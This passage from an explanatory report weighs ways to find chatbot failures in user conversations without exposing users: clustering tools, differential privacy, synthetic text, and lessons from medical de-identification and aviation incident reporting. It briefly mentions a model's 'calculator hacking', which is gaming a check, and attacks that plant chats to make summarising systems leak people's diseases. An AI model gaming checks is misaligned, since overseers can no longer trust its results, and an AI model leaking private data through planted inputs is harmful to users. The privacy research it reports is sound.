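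WildChat was also a poor test for some questions because its users do more casual and creative writing than Claude's. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading groups on Claude conversations. For example, "did the user accept the answer?" might be much easier to judge when someone asks for a poem than when someone asks about a contract and leaves to consult a lawyer. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had made the descriptions misleading.

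METR checked some of the model's judgements without reading private conversations. It had asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, so it compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. A developer could check failure labels in a similar way, by adding invented conversations with known errors to the sample and counting how many the model labels correctly. Real errors may be harder to spot than invented ones, but this would at least give a rough error rate for each question.

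### Which diagnostic tasks can groups and counts serve?

| Task | What groups and counts allow |
|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Often, if it is common and a question brings it out |
| Confirming it | No, because the exact question and reply are missing |
| Reproducing it | No, because there is nothing to replay |
| Finding its cause | Clues only, such as a rise on one date or in one language |
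| Estimating its frequency | Roughly, if it is common and someone has checked the labels |
| Checking a fix | Only whether a common failure has become rarer |

Grouping conversations is most useful for revealing patterns that no single transcript would show. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but together they exposed a coordinated operation. Clio also helped Anthropic find faults in its safety classifiers. The researchers compared how often the classifiers flagged each group with another model's rating of how concerning the group was. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

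This method would also have suited Anthropic's 2025 bug that put Thai characters into English answers. Checking each conversation for stray characters, yes or no, and counting the results by date and model version might have revealed the problem within days without exposing anyone. The counts would not have identified the faulty configuration, but they would have shown engineers which day's changes to examine.

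Rare failures are harder to report because each group must reach a minimum size. OpenAI's system publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues. If each user contributed one conversation to a sample of 250,000, a failure would have to occur in at least one in 2,500 conversations to form its own group. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, so a sample of 250,000 replies would contain about 88 cases, too few to publish.

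False alarms can also outnumber real cases when a failure is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a certain failure, and that the labelling model catches 90% of these cases but also flags 2% of the conversations without it. These rates are invented, but a 2% false-alarm rate would be good for a subtle judgement. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the model would flag 225 real failures and 4,995 false ones. The published rate would be 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate, and a researcher with only the counts couldn't detect the error.

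Comparing counts before and after a change can still be informative if the false-alarm rate stays the same. METR's sample spanned the release of a new Claude model for a similar reason, to compare usage before and after. The comparison would probably work well for a failure that occurs in one in ten conversations. In the example above, however, even a complete fix would lower the published rate only from 2.09% to 2.00%, a drop about twice as large as the typical random difference between two samples of this size. A new model's style might also differ enough to change the false-alarm rate, which could easily hide the improvement.

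Confirming or reproducing a failure requires the conversation itself. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it uses a safety version of Clio without the minimum group sizes or the automated privacy check, and a few authorised staff can open the conversations in any group that looks suspicious.

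## Can differential privacy reveal a rare failure?

Anthropic Insights drops small groups and has a model check its descriptions, but researchers got past both protections on a copy of the system by planting their own chats. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result, even if an attacker uses a trick nobody foresaw. The same limit applies to engineers looking for a failure, so they may miss a rare one that appears in only a few people's data.

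### The definition

Suppose a procedure *M* takes a collection of conversations and publishes something about them, such as a count. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

for every possible choice of *D*, *D′* and *E*, where:

- *D* and *D′* are two collections that differ by one record, for example with and without Ewan Tulloch's chat about lithium
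- *E* is a set of possible results, such as all reports that mention lithium
- Pr is a probability that comes from the random noise *M* adds
- e is about 2.718, so e^ε is the largest factor by which one record can raise the probability of a result
- δ is a small extra allowance, often one in a million or less

When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure ε-differential privacy. Suppose a report would have a 1% chance of mentioning lithium without Tulloch's chat. Including the chat can raise that chance to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, or 1.1% at ε = 0.1.

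Nothing anyone later does with the published result can weaken the guarantee, so a developer can share the result with any model or researcher. But if the developer publishes several results about the same records, their ε values add up. Developers therefore speak of a privacy budget, and each new result uses part of it.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Google's system to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. It treats each conversation as a record, and its published results have a total ε of at most 0.04, which is a very strong guarantee for a single conversation. For someone who had 50 of these conversations, the guarantee weakens to ε = 50 × 0.04 = 2, so that person's data as a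 whole could make a result up to 7.4 times as likely.

### The limit on detection

Suppose an engineer has an alarm, meaning a rule for deciding from the published results that a new failure exists. Let α be the probability that the alarm goes off when there is no failure. Then add the data of one user who experienced the failure. If *E* in the definition is "the alarm goes off", pure ε-differential privacy limits the new probability of *E* to at most e^ε · α. With ε = 1 and α = 1%, the engineer has at most a 2.7% chance of noticing the failure.

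Each further affected user can multiply the probability by e^ε again, so for *k* users the limit is e^(*k*ε) · α. To have an 80% chance of detection with a 1% false-alarm rate, the engineer needs

e^(*k*ε) ≥ 80, or *k* ≥ ln 80 / ε ≈ 4.38 / ε.

| ε | Best possible chance of detecting one affected user | Fewest affected users for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 44 |
| 0.04 | 1.0% | 110 |

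No alarm can do better than these numbers. The same inequality limits an attacker trying to find out whether Tulloch's chat is in the data, so a developer can't relax it for engineers without also relaxing it for attackers.

Detecting a rare failure requires enough affected users, but it also depends heavily on whether the engineer already knows what to look for. If the engineer counts a known failure that otherwise never happens, five cases at ε = 1 trigger a well-set alarm about 83% of the time, which is close to the theoretical limit.

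An unknown failure is much harder to find because the developer has to publish a word or description that nobody listed in advance. Under a pure guarantee, any word that could appear in a report must also have some chance of appearing when no user has typed it. Developers avoid this problem by allowing a small δ and publishing a word only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this threshold. If each conversation can contribute up to five keywords, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is 66. A word would then need to occur in about 70 conversations to have an 80% chance of being published. This assumes the software picks the same keyword each time, which is doubtful if some users complain of "Thai letters" and others of "gibberish".

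### Counting a known failure

Once someone has identified a failure, differential privacy makes a count of the conversations containing it only slightly less accurate. The usual method adds random noise to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values increasingly unlikely. If each user contributes at most one conversation, adding or removing a user changes the count by at most one. The probability that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is then e^(−ε*t*). At ε = 1, the noisy count is within about 3 of the true count 95% of the time.

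Suppose a failure occurs 90 times in a million conversations. After adding noise to protect privacy, the developer might publish 88 or 92. The true count would vary by about 19 either way from month to month by chance alone, so the noise makes little practical difference.

The noise has to grow with the number of conversations each user can contribute. If one user can contribute up to 100, removing that user could change the count by 100, so the noise has to be 100 times as large. The noise would then stay within about 300, and the developer could learn almost nothing from a count of 90.

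The developer could instead count affected users, or use only a few randomly chosen conversations from each user. Counting users seems right for a case like Allan Brooks's, since his 300 hours with ChatGPT harmed one person. But limiting the number of conversations per user understates how often a failure occurs if it happens mostly to heavy users.

Repeated publication has a similar effect. Suppose the developer publishes a count every week for a year and wants a total ε of 1, with at most one conversation per user per week. If the guarantee protects single conversations, each one appears in only one weekly count, and the noise stays within 3. If it protects users, the same person may appear in all 52 counts, so each count gets an ε of only 1/52 and its noise can reach about 156. Protecting users is closer to what most people would expect from a privacy promise, but it adds far more noise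 when a developer monitors failures continuously.

### Adding noise on the user's device

In these examples the developer holds the true data and adds noise once, to the total. If users don't trust the developer, their own devices can add noise before sending anything. In the simplest version, each device has a 73% chance (at ε = 1) of reporting truthfully whether the failure happened, and otherwise reports the opposite. The developer can correct for the expected number of false reports, but with a million users the estimate could be off by about 1,900, so the 90 failures would be undetectable.

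*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the harder task of finding groups of at least 100 similar queries in two large collections. At ε = 4, the method using central noise found 96% of these groups in one collection and 100% in the other. Two other methods relied entirely on noise added on users' devices. The better one found 3% and 14%, and the other found none.

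In their own method, a compromise, each device adds a little noise and splits its contribution between two servers, neither of which can read it alone. The servers can reconstruct only the noisy total for a group. The method found 91% and 92% of the groups, but it protects users only if the two servers' operators don't secretly pool what they receive.

### Google's framework

Google's Urania produces a report similar to that of Anthropic Insights and starts the same way, by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into numbers. A private algorithm then finds the centre of each group, adding enough noise that no single conversation can move a centre much. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the group sizes and skips groups that then look too small.

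Next, a model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and picks up to five keywords for each summary from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model writes the group's title and description from these keywords alone. Because it isn't given the conversations or their summaries, an attacker can't use a planted chat to make it copy someone's details.

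Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and compared it with a simplified, non-private copy of Clio. The total ε below is the sum of the budgets for finding the groups, measuring their size, building the keyword list and counting the keywords.

| Total ε | Share of the non-private system's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
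| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strongest of these settings is mathematically weak, since e^5 is about 148. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of groups fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that private grouping systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Unusual conversations seem most likely to be left out, and those are the ones an engineer would search for new failures.

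A model acting as judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that Urania's descriptions are useful, because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the descriptions separately. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The non-private system filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. If the chatbot had been failing only in Russian, Urania's title would not have revealed it.

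The results are better with much more data and broad questions. In the Gemini study, Tucker-Ray and colleagues sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups and dropped any group with fewer than 50. They also had a model answer yes-or-no questions about each conversation and published noisy percentages.

In groups about social media trends, users threw away an image and started again with nearly the same request about twice as often as they asked for a small change. This could help a developer look for failures because it suggests that many first attempts disappoint people, but the percentages don't show what was wrong with the images.

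The study's very low ε is probably due largely to random sampling. If the software uses only one conversation in 100 and nobody knows which, an ε of 1 for the sample becomes about 0.017 for the whole population. But sampling also leaves out about 99% of the failures.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system that avoids Urania's private grouping step. It counts keywords across all conversations, publishes those whose noisy counts pass a threshold, and has a model propose topics from them. It then sorts the conversations into these topics and repeats the process within each one. The researchers compared the two systems on six collections of short texts, such as questions to a bank and film reviews. At ε = 0.1, Urania could not produce a reasonable number of groups or describe them well. Calliope's descriptions matched the texts much better, even though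 Urania had twice the total ε.

When privacy is strong, Calliope's topics are broader but still coherent. If no keywords pass the threshold, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge alone. The result would look like a sensible list of what people ask chatbots, but it couldn't include a failure outside that knowledge. Cohen and colleagues say that distinguishing real new trends from noise and measuring how well the system works with user-level privacy remain open problems.

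An engineer would also want to know which attributes occur together, such as a failure, a language and a tool. According to *SHIP* (2026), most existing methods publish a separate noisy count for each attribute. An engineer could learn from these counts that a failure is common and that many users write in Thai, but not whether the failure happens mostly in Thai.

### Synthetic conversations

Developers can also use differential privacy to generate invented conversations that resemble the real collection as a whole, whereas differentially private rewriting adds noise to one person's text at a time. Researchers can read and search the invented conversations as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) presents this as the main advantage over adding noise to the answer to each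 question.

The most common method trains a language model on the real text. At each step, the software limits how much any one example can change the model and then adds noise. The trained model can generate as many new texts as needed.

In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts survive this process. They used two collections of about 200,000 texts, one about invented creatures and one of recent news, so that the models could not have learned the answers beforehand. They generated synthetic versions, trained a fresh copy of the same model on them, and asked it short questions. Each answer appeared in about 200 of the original creature texts and at least 200 of the original news texts.

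| What the model trained on | Correct answers about creatures | Correct answers about news |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| The original texts | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic texts without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Private synthetic texts, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Private synthetic texts, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Differentially private synthetic news noticeably helped the model learn a fact only if the fact had appeared in about 600 or more articles. Facts that had appeared in a single text were lost, although the model learned only about 2% of those even from non-private synthetic texts.

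The private texts still looked realistic. At ε = 10, their overall resemblance to the creature texts fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 on a standard scale. The researchers suggest that the training limits mainly suppress names and numbers, because rare words would otherwise change the model the most. If so, a synthetic version of Marta Quill's conversation might still show a worried pharmacist arguing about a dose, but with the wrong medicine and number of milligrams. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) likewise found that synthetic Reddit posts from a privately trained model had little value for later analysis.

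The facts that a model failed to learn from the synthetic texts were probably already missing from those texts. When the researchers trained a model privately on the original texts instead, it did only slightly better. An engineer reading the synthetic texts might still notice facts that the model failed to learn.

Bao and colleagues avoid this kind of training. Their method averages groups of similar texts, adds noise to the averages and turns each noisy average back into text. It deliberately leaves out rare texts, because even a differentially private system can produce something uncomfortably close to one person's unusual message. In a collection of real chatbot queries, 70% had too few close neighbours to count as common. At ε = 4, the synthetic texts included something similar to 74% of the common queries, but to only 22% of all queries. Without the noise, the figure for all queries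 rose only to 28%, so most of the loss comes from excluding rare texts.

Engineers might still find failures that ordinary requests trigger by sending the user messages from synthetic conversations to the real chatbot and checking its replies. Bad replies already in the synthetic conversations are weaker evidence, because the model that generated them may have fabricated the failures. But if a failure depends on a rare disease or an odd username, the synthetic messages probably won't contain the trigger.

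### Protection against future attacks

Defenders of differential privacy argue that, in return for these losses, it provides a mathematical limit that applies even to attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a test covers only attacks that somebody has tried. Google Research adds that protection that relies on a model to remove private details may stop working when the developer changes the model.

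The history of attacks on Clio supports this argument. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tried to detect whether a sensitive chat was present in a collection of 100 invented ones by checking how closely any published description resembled it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.58 against their simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. With 200 runs, chance alone typically shifts such a score by about 0.04, so the test barely distinguished the two systems, and it made the Clio-like one look fairly safe. Less than a year later, Annamalai and colleagues showed that planted chats could make such a system reveal people's diseases.

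But the guarantee is strong only when ε is small. Liu and colleagues ran Urania at ε = 21 in that test, which allows one chat to make a result up to e^21, or about 1.3 billion, times as likely. That limit rules out almost nothing, so the evidence of safety at that setting comes from the test rather than from the guarantee.

Google Research also goes too far in saying that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of diseases, which gave the attacker the best possible conditions. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident guesses were right, depending on which model Urania used. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. In the same attack on Clio, all of the attacker's confident guesses were right.

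A small ε also protects users only if the software implements differential privacy correctly. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes common implementation mistakes. The guarantee covers only what the developer publishes. The original conversations stay on the developer's servers, where staff, hackers or a court might still access them.

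A company with as many users as Google can choose a small ε and still learn about common failures, because the noise in a count doesn't grow with the number of users. A small developer with 10,000 conversations would have only ten cases of a failure that affects one in 1,000. At ε = 1, ten cases are enough for a useful count if the developer already knows about the failure, but far too few for an unlisted keyword to reach the threshold of 66.

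## How do medicine and aviation learn from incidents while protecting the people in them?

If a developer has only ten cases of a rare failure, noisy counts may never reveal it, so someone has to read the cases. Hospitals and airlines faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A dangerous drug reaction or a near miss between two aircraft may happen only a few times a year, and the account of it may expose a patient or incriminate a pilot. Medicine mostly removes identifying details before sharing a record, while American aviation removes them after analysts could question the person who reported the incident.

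### What American law removes from a medical record

American hospitals and insurers that want to share patient records must follow the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The US Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rule and describes two ways to de-identify a record. Once a hospital or insurer has used either method, the rule no longer restricts who may have the record.

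The simpler way, called Safe Harbor, is to delete 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household:

- names, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints
- places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a ZIP code can usually stay
- all dates except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
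- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. If a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university, the hospital has to remove that too. But merely knowing about re-identification studies does not count as actual knowledge, so the recent work on AI agents would not by itself require a hospital to remove more.

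The other way is to have a statistical expert judge that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and document why. HHS sets no numerical threshold because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can look up. In its example, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same record could be riskier in North Carolina. Some experts put an expiry date on their judgement because technology changes.

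Hospitals can also share a *limited data set*, which HIPAA still treats as private information. According to the rule in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the hospital must remove 16 direct identifiers but may keep exact dates, towns and ZIP codes. It can share the data only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in the data.

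Suppose Ewan Tulloch, the harbour pilot, lives in the United States and follows the chatbot's advice to take ibuprofen with his lithium. He starts taking the ibuprofen on 3 March 2026 and arrives at a hospital on 9 March with a tremor and confusion.

| Detail in his record | Safe Harbor | One result an expert might approve | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewan Tulloch | Goes | Goes | Goes |
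| Harbour pilot | Stays, unless the hospital knows it could identify him | "Works in shipping" | Stays |
| Norhaven | State only | State only | Stays |
| Lithium and ibuprofen | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 3 March and 9 March 2026 | 2026 and 2026 | 12 May and 18 May 2026 | Stay |

Safe Harbor removes the dates of Tulloch's ibuprofen use, tremor and lithium blood test, so a reader can't tell whether he took the ibuprofen six days before the tremor or six months after it. The interval would probably remain in the record only if a doctor had written "six days after starting ibuprofen".

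The limited data set keeps the whole sequence of events, but it relies on the recipient to honor a data use agreement. HHS cannot act directly against a recipient who breaks the agreement unless HIPAA also covers that recipient. Even a limited data set can omit the cause of a failure. When HHS wrote the rule, some people asked it to allow medical device serial numbers in these data sets to help with recalls and patient safety. HHS refused because it thought the privacy risk was too great.

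### Shifting the dates

In the expert's version, both of Tulloch's dates have moved by 70 days, so they are still six days apart. *How does date-rounding affect phylodynamic inference for public health?* (2025) suggests doing the same with virus samples. A laboratory adds the same secret number of days to every date, outside scientists work out how fast the outbreak grew, and the laboratory subtracts the number from any date in their results.

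Hospitals usually shift each patient's dates by a different random amount, which hides the real dates better, but patients' records no longer line up with each other. A researcher can still see that Tulloch fell ill six days after taking ibuprofen, but not that five other patients came in the same night. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* gives the example of patients who wait too long for care on a busy day. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) adds that shifting dates can make it impossible to calculate how many beds were full or how much work each nurse had.

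Shifting the dates in chat transcripts would have the same effect. Moving all of a user's dates by the same amount would have preserved the long gap between messages that was the clue to Claude Code's erased reasoning. But if each user's dates had moved by a different amount, the jump in complaints on 29 August 2025 would have been spread over many dates, and nobody could have matched it to that day's load-balancing change. A developer could avoid this by moving all users' dates by the same secret number of days, but then anyone who recognised one event and knew when it happened could work out all the other dates.

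*Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* (Cohen, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pseudonymisation reduces the reliability of research and how well it protects patients, using almost four million stays in Paris hospitals. It considered an attacker who had the research data and knew a patient's sex, date of birth, dates in hospital, any date of death, and which hospitals the patient had visited. Given the full dataset with real dates, this attacker could identify 94% of patients.

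Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount barely reduced the number of unique patients, because the gaps between someone's hospital stays are often unique. Shifting the birth date separately, or each stay separately, cut that number by a factor of two to four, depending on the size of the shifts. But shifting each stay separately distorted the survival times of patients with pancreatic cancer and could put two stays in the wrong order. A single shift per patient of up to 100 days left the survival results almost unchanged, whereas shifts of more than seven days blurred the weekly rise and fall of flu. The right way to alter the data therefore depends on the question being studied, which a developer sharing transcripts of unexplained failures doesn't yet know.

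Giving researchers fewer records reduced the risk much more. Across the studies, the attacker's median success rate was 0.9% for a random patient, who might not be in the data at all, but 99% for a patient the attacker knew was in it. This matters to anyone who publishes a small set of failure reports, because a user who complained publicly about a chatbot may have revealed that their conversation is in the set.

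Moving all of a patient's dates by the same amount preserves the connections within a record, as consistent substitutes for names do. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), a tool for medical notes, does both, using a secret key to replace names. If a hospital uses a new key for each release, nobody can link the substitutes in one release to those in another. However, the tool's developers say it doesn't stop someone from recognising a patient by the details that remain.

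### How much medicine goes missing

De-identification software also deletes medical facts by mistake. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of American hospital records. The researchers had put invented identifiers into both, so they knew which words the tools should remove. For three tools on each collection, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrong deletions and decided whether each had changed the clinical meaning.

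The last column below is a rough estimate of harmful deletions per document. It is the total number of wrong deletions times the share that changed the meaning, divided by the number of documents.

| Tool and collection | Wrong deletions | Share that changed clinical meaning | Harmful deletions per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deidentify (adapted), letters | 18,485 | 4% | 4 |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio, letters | 29,609 | 3% | 4 |
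| Llama 3.3, letters | 2,404 | 18% | 2 |
| Deidentify, summaries | 31,381 | 89% | 14 |
| ClinicalBERT, summaries | 16,532 | 53% | 4 |
| Llama 3.3, summaries | 50,158 | 50% | 13 |

Llama probably did the least damage on the letters because it made so few wrong deletions, even though its percentages were the worst. It also missed only 66 of the 7,280 identifying tokens there. Physicians rated most of each tool's harmful deletions as serious. ClinicalBERT's result on the summaries may make it look better than it is, since its developers had trained it on the same collection.

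The tools ranked differently on the two collections, which is common. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. A developer can't assume that a filter that works well on hospital letters will work on chats.

Aghakasiri and colleagues also tested an automatic measure of clinical loss, which checks whether a model would assign the same diagnosis codes before and after cleaning. Its scores barely correlated with human judgements on the discharge summaries (0.04, where 1 is perfect) and correlated negatively on the letters. Losing a test result or a previous operation from the record can affect treatment without changing the diagnosis code. The comparison used only 20 documents, but it is a reason to distrust automatic scores that nobody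 has checked against human judgement.

European and Canadian regulators publish the clinical trial reports that drug companies submit to them, with personal details removed. Both recommend a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09, or about one in 11, so each participant should be hard to tell apart from at least ten others. This is easy to achieve in a table of side effects but much harder in the narratives about participants who died or had serious reactions, because each describes one person's illness in detail. Companies have often blacked out large parts of these narratives, although the European Medicines Agency tells them not to remove narratives completely. After these redactions, a reader may learn that two people had liver failure, but not when it began or what else they were taking.

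*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes checking each document's privacy risk separately instead of relying on an average. Software simulates an attacker by listing people the document might describe, with enough names to include the right person with, say, 95% confidence. If the list has only three names, the hospital withholds the document or redacts more. This would suit failure reports because the risk varies greatly between conversations, but the developer would need a realistic set of candidates to test against.

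### Can patients still be identified?

Even a carefully de-identified medical note contains clues to who the patient is. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) lists jobs, places, family relationships and long medical histories among these clues. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could identify people from such clues in 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system.

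The researchers removed HIPAA identifiers with Philter, a standard tool, then trained a small language model on notes from 80% of the patients. The model was trained to predict the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, as well as the month and year of the note. For each of the remaining patients, the researchers searched a database for everyone who matched the predictions and calculated the chance that a random pick from those matches would be the right person.

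At the most successful setting, the chance was 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% from always guessing the most common answers. The attack assumes a lot, because the attacker needs a list of every patient and notes with known answers to train the model. But it was also crude, because the researchers used a small model of a type introduced in 2018 and ignored the rest of the note once they had a list of matches. An agent that could search the web for an unusual job or accident would probably identify some patients much more easily.

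Jiang and colleagues warn that a 0.34% risk would expose over 800,000 of the 278 million Americans who live in cities. That would happen only if an attacker had notes and a matching database for all of them, and if the New York result held everywhere.

They also compared how well a model could guess a patient's borough from different versions of a note. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 82.8 with the original notes, 78.4 with the cleaned notes and 58.6 with only the diagnosis. They conclude that most of the risk comes from information that people consider safe to share. That is fair for guessing boroughs but not for identifying patients, because the original notes contain names that anyone can read. Some of the 78.4 may also come from identifiers that Philter missed. Still, the result shows that removing names and addresses does little to hide where someone lives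 from a model that has seen many similar patients.

### Why drug reaction reports need a story

A doctor who suspects a medicine has harmed a patient can report it to the manufacturer or to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A valid report needs a suspected drug, a reaction, a reporter and an identifiable patient. "Identifiable" means only that a real patient exists, so initials or an age can be enough. The reporter gives contact details so that safety staff can ask questions.

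Many people who take a drug would have fallen ill anyway, so assessors often have to judge whether the drug was the cause. They look at when the illness began, whether it improved when the patient stopped the drug, whether it came back when the patient took the drug again, and what else might explain it. The Naranjo scale, a questionnaire from 1981, assigns points to the answers. A total of five to eight means the drug is a "probable" cause, and one to four means it is a "possible" one.

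Suppose a patient's liver tests become abnormal after a course of a new antibiotic. The case scores two points because the problem followed the drug, one because it improved after the patient stopped taking it, two because the doctor ruled out other causes, and one because a laboratory test confirmed it. The total is six, so the antibiotic is a probable cause. If someone deletes the dates and a reader can no longer tell the order of events, the first two items score nothing. The total falls to three, and the antibiotic becomes only a possible cause.

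In Tulloch's case, safety staff might ask his doctor for his lithium levels before and after the ibuprofen, the doses, his kidney function, and whether the tremor stopped. The doctor can look these up in the full medical record and send only the answers. Outside AI researchers could similarly ask a developer whether the correct dose appeared in a conversation before the chatbot gave the wrong one, and an engineer with the transcript could answer without sending it.

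The FDA publishes data files that list the drug, the reaction, and details such as the patient's age and sex, but not the narrative. Researchers can use these files to notice that a reaction occurs unusually often with one drug. They then need individual cases to find out why, as with counts of conversations.

If a reaction returns when a doctor gives a patient the suspected drug again, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it, but the test is often too dangerous to try. Engineers can replay a failed AI conversation without harming anyone, but they need the exact wording, whereas a drug safety assessor can usually work from a doctor's summary.

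### Aviation asks questions first

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made a similar mistake weeks earlier and survived. According to NASA (2021), those pilots told their own airline but had no way to warn others.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 to provide one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, and the space agency NASA runs it. As AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (2025) explains, the FAA realised that people would hesitate to confess their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. A report goes through these steps:

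1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened and gives a name and phone number in a separate part of the form.
2. Experienced aviation specialists read the report. If they see an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to the people who can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask about anything unclear or missing.
4. NASA sends the part with the name back to the reporter, with a date stamp as proof of the report, and keeps no copy. It also removes the names of other people and companies from the account.
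5. NASA adds the account to a database that anyone can search.

NASA's analysts can find out which details matter before deleting any. By questioning a pilot, they may learn that the cockpit had just switched to a new display, a detail that no filter could have preserved if the pilot's report left it out. OpenAI reportedly works in the opposite order, using software to remove personal details before a contractor reads the chat. An AI developer that copied NASA would let a few people diagnose the failure from the full transcript, then share a version that kept whatever had caused it. However, those few people would see everything, and nobody could ask the user another question once the name was deleted.

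The law protects reporters in two ways. NASA (2016) cites a federal regulation that bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, though it excludes accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still take action, but it may waive the penalty. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must have been unintentional, and the person must have sent the report within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. The pilot can use the date-stamped strip to show when the report was sent.

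By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and was getting about 7,944 a month (NASA, 2017). It had sent over 6,350 alerts, about one for every 234 reports.

Phone calls are expensive, however. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, but only 20% went through the full process of contacting the person who filed the report, writing a summary and publishing it. The programme's director said its funding had not risen since 1997. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could phone only a tiny share of them, though its software could ask one or two questions when a user presses the thumbs-down button.

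The number of reports also doesn't reliably show how often something happens. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the database as a statistical sample, since it contains only what people noticed and chose to report. The waiver probably skews the database further, because a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that might bring a penalty than a hazard that wouldn't. Airlines find some of the events that reports miss by using software to scan flight recorder data for anything unusual, and many then encourage the crew to explain what happened. A developer could similarly use a classifier to find suspicious conversations and ask those users for permission to read them.

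### Protecting a hospital's own analysis

Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send their reports and analyses of medical errors to a *patient safety organisation*, which collects them from many hospitals and looks for patterns. The law makes this material privileged, so with narrow exceptions nobody can obtain it for a lawsuit or use it as evidence in court. This lets a hospital write frankly that two nurses confused similar bottles without giving a patient's lawyer evidence to use against it.

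The privilege protects the hospital more than the patient, who may never see the most honest account of what went wrong. The law limits this by excluding the original medical record from the privilege, so an injured patient can still use it in court. If lawmakers gave AI developers a similar privilege, they would need to exclude transcripts too. Otherwise a company could label a damaging conversation as safety work and hide it from the person the company had harmed.

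### Where the comparison fails

A fixed list of details to delete, like HIPAA's, suits medical records better than chatbot conversations. A patient's name almost never causes the illness, so a hospital can remove it from nearly every record without losing evidence of the cause. In a chat, the name can cause the failure, as it did when ChatGPT broke off at "David Mayer". Spelling, tone and the order of the messages can also cause failures.

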